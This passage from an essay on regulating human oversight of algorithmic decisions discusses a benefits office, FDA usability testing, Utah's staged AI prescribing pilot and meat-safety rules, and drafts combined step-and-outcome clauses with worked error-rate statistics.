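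All three policies depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong, which Green thinks they do badly. Worse, Green argues, the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. If a benefits system has a high error rate, a ministry can answer critics by pointing to the officer who signs each refusal. The ministry keeps the system and the supplier avoids blame, while the officer becomes responsible for errors that nobody has shown officers can catch.

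Under the proposed alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show with evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could proceed. At the benefits office, for example, officers could review old claims with known answers at the planned 90 seconds a file. If they caught only two of 12 wrongful refusals, the ministry would have to change the plan or give up the system.

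The US Food and Drug Administration already asks for something similar for medical devices. In 2016 guidance, it recommends that makers of certain devices, such as pumps that deliver drugs into a vein, test whether people can use them safely before selling them. At least 15 typical users from each user group carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. Fifteen people are enough to expose a confusing screen but too few to prove that serious mistakes are rare, because the true failure rate could be as high as 18% even if all 15 succeeded.

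The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems is harder to establish than the claim that people oversee systems poorly. A survey of what agencies require can't show that they would have rejected a system if no oversight clause had been available, although some plausibly would have.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price give grounds for another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), pointing out that people in automated processes have many roles besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, treating someone with dignity, or slowing a process down. An officer who can't outperform the software may still be worth having if claimants need someone to listen to them. This is a good argument against using the hit rate as the only test, but it doesn't help an agency that defends its system by claiming that officers catch the software's mistakes.

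A defender of a new system could also object to a double standard, since nobody makes agencies prove that their existing processes work. The Los Angeles court used no AI in its reviews and caught none of the six defective requests that researchers found. A new system should therefore be compared with what the agency does now. If unaided officers wrongly refuse 30 claimants a day, a system that leaves ten wrongful refusals a day after review would be an improvement, even if officers catch few of its errors.

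The most practical difficulty is that a trial before launch can't reproduce long-term routine use, because officers in a trial are alert and know that someone is watching. Requiring proof beforehand would keep out systems that people plainly can't oversee, but someone still has to check what happens after launch.

### Utah's shrinking checks on an AI prescriber

A regulator can instead begin with a strict step and relax it as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

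1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

The physician is in the loop only in the first stage. Later checks can correct a prescription but can't prevent it. This is easier to accept here than for most drugs because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Most patients who get the wrong cream can stop using it, though some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy.

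A count of patients is weak evidence by itself that the system is safe. If 5% of the AI's choices were wrong, the first 100 patients would include about five mistakes. A physician who caught 40% of them would record two, so the system would seem to have an error rate of 2%. A physician who approved everything unread would record none. A regulator who relied on these records would therefore relax the checks soonest where physicians reviewed the AI's choices least carefully.

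To avoid this, someone else could recheck some of the approvals or plant a few errors. Even with a perfect physician and no mistakes in 100 patients, the results would rule out only error rates above about 3%. The regulator should also decide in advance which results would stop the programme from moving to the next stage.

A weekly sample of 20 prescriptions can miss an increase in the error rate. If the rate rose from 1% to 5%, the sample would contain at least one error in 64% of weeks, up from 18%. One week with an error would be weak evidence of a change, so somebody has to add up the results over time.

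The rules should also allow checks to tighten again, as factory inspection rules have long done. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, an inspector who rejects two of five consecutive batches moves to stricter sampling, and returns to normal only after accepting five in a row. A rule for AI could also send a system back to the first stage after any major software update.

### Plans that firms write and test themselves

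The fourth combination is management-based regulation, Coglianese and Lazer's term for rules that require each organisation to plan how it will control its own risks. It must write the plan, follow it and keep records. The plan's content is up to the organisation, which usually knows more than the regulator about where things could go wrong.

Food safety has the longest experience with such rules. A 1996 US rule requires meat plants to write the kind of plan described earlier, with a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, at each point where contamination could occur. A plan for the benefits office might identify the summary screen as a point where officers could lose control, because it can omit excluded money. The office could allow serious omissions in no more than one summary in 100, check a sample every week, and turn the screen off if omissions exceeded that limit.

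A plan, like a signature, can be a mere formality, and an office could copy one from a consultant. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms have less reason to plan well when their interests differ from the public's, which is a serious concern for an office under pressure to save money. Some evidence suggests that planning can still change behaviour. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared factories across US states and found that toxic releases fell more at those in the 14 states that required pollution prevention plans. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the laws might not explain the whole difference.

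The 1996 rule also combined plans with a test of results. Inspectors sampled meat for salmonella, and a plant that repeatedly had too many positive samples could lose the inspectors it needed to operate. A Texas beef processor that had failed the tests sued, and in *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001) a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The statute dealt with insanitary conditions inside the plant, but salmonella could already be in the meat when it arrived, so a clean plant could fail the tests.

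Drafters of rules on AI could easily make the same mistake. If a ministry judged the office by how many wrongful refusals it sent out, careful officers might fail because the supplier had delivered a worse system, while careless officers with an excellent system would pass. The test has to compare the errors reviewers receive with the errors they let through.

Colorado's 2024 law would have applied this approach to AI by requiring firms to run a risk management programme for high-risk systems and assess the impact of those systems every year. The legislature replaced the law before it took effect.

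### Three clauses for the benefits office

A drafter who wants only a step could write:

> A named officer must sign each refusal before the office sends it.

One who wants only an outcome could write:

> Officers must reverse at least 75% of wrongful refusals before the office sends them, and overturn no more than 6% of correct ones.

The conscientious officer would barely meet this second clause. The clause sets a figure for each kind of error, so officers can't meet it by paying everyone. But it doesn't specify who measures the result or how.

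A combined clause needs more words:

> 1. A named officer must decide each refusal, and no officer may decide more than 43 files a day.
> 2. Each month, an inspector from outside the office must re-review 200 refusals and 50 overrides, chosen at random after officers have decided them. The office fails if six or more of the refusals are wrong, or if fewer than 15 of the overrides are right.
> 3. The office must pass the same test on past claims before it starts using the system.
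> 4. After three passes in a row, the office may raise the daily limit by a quarter. After a failure or a major software update, the limit returns to 43.
> 5. If a claimant disputes a refusal, the office must show from its records that the officer opened the relevant evidence. If it can't, a different officer must decide the claim again within five working days.

The threshold of six wrong refusals distinguishes good reviewing from none fairly well. At the current error rate, an office whose officers all performed like the conscientious one would fail in about 6% of months, and an office that signed everything unread would pass in about 6%. The overrides provide a second check. Conscientious officers would be right in about 21 of their 50 overrides, while officers who overrode files at random would be right in two or three. An office that never overrode anything would fail however good the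 system was, because it would have no correct overrides to show.

The table compares the three clauses over a month of 20 working days.

| | Step only | Outcome only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officers' time** | Under 3 hours if they sign unread | Up to 667 hours, or less if the office finds a quicker way | About 667 hours at first, less if the limit rises |
| **Checking** | Almost none | About 31 hours to build 62 planted errors, if anyone tests | About 35 hours |
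| **Evidence** | Signatures | A test result, possibly from the office's own test | Caseloads, file logs and re-reviewed decisions |
| **Likely evasion** | Signing unread | Planting easy errors or warning officers | Leaving difficult claims undecided, or influencing the inspector |

The inspection in the combined clause adds only about 5% to the cost of reading the files. Most of the expense is officers' time, which the fourth paragraph lets the office reduce. Four increases would take at least a year and raise the limit from 43 to about 105 files a day. If 150 of the 240 files were simple, as in the earlier example, an officer could still read the rest properly at that pace, and the office would need three officers instead of six. The trial before launch would take nearly 80 hours, because officers like the conscientious one would have to decide about 570 past claims to produce 50 overrides.

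The combined clause can also give the wrong result when nobody cheats. If the supplier improved the system until only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, the same conscientious officers would fail, because only about one in eight of their overrides would be right. Their failure might be a useful warning that they were now spoiling more decisions than they fixed. But if the ministry still wanted those officers, because a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful payment, it would have to lower the figure of 15.

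The easiest way to evade the rule is to delay decisions, because an undecided claim never enters the inspector's sample. A deadline for every decision would help if the office had to pay the claimant provisionally whenever it missed one. The second paragraph is also useless for an employer that dismisses two people a year, because there is almost nothing to sample. That employer would have to rely on the first and fifth paragraphs, with a requirement to give each case enough time in place of the daily limit. A ministry with 50 agencies that make very different decisions could replace the fixed limit with a plan from each agency and keep the outside inspection.
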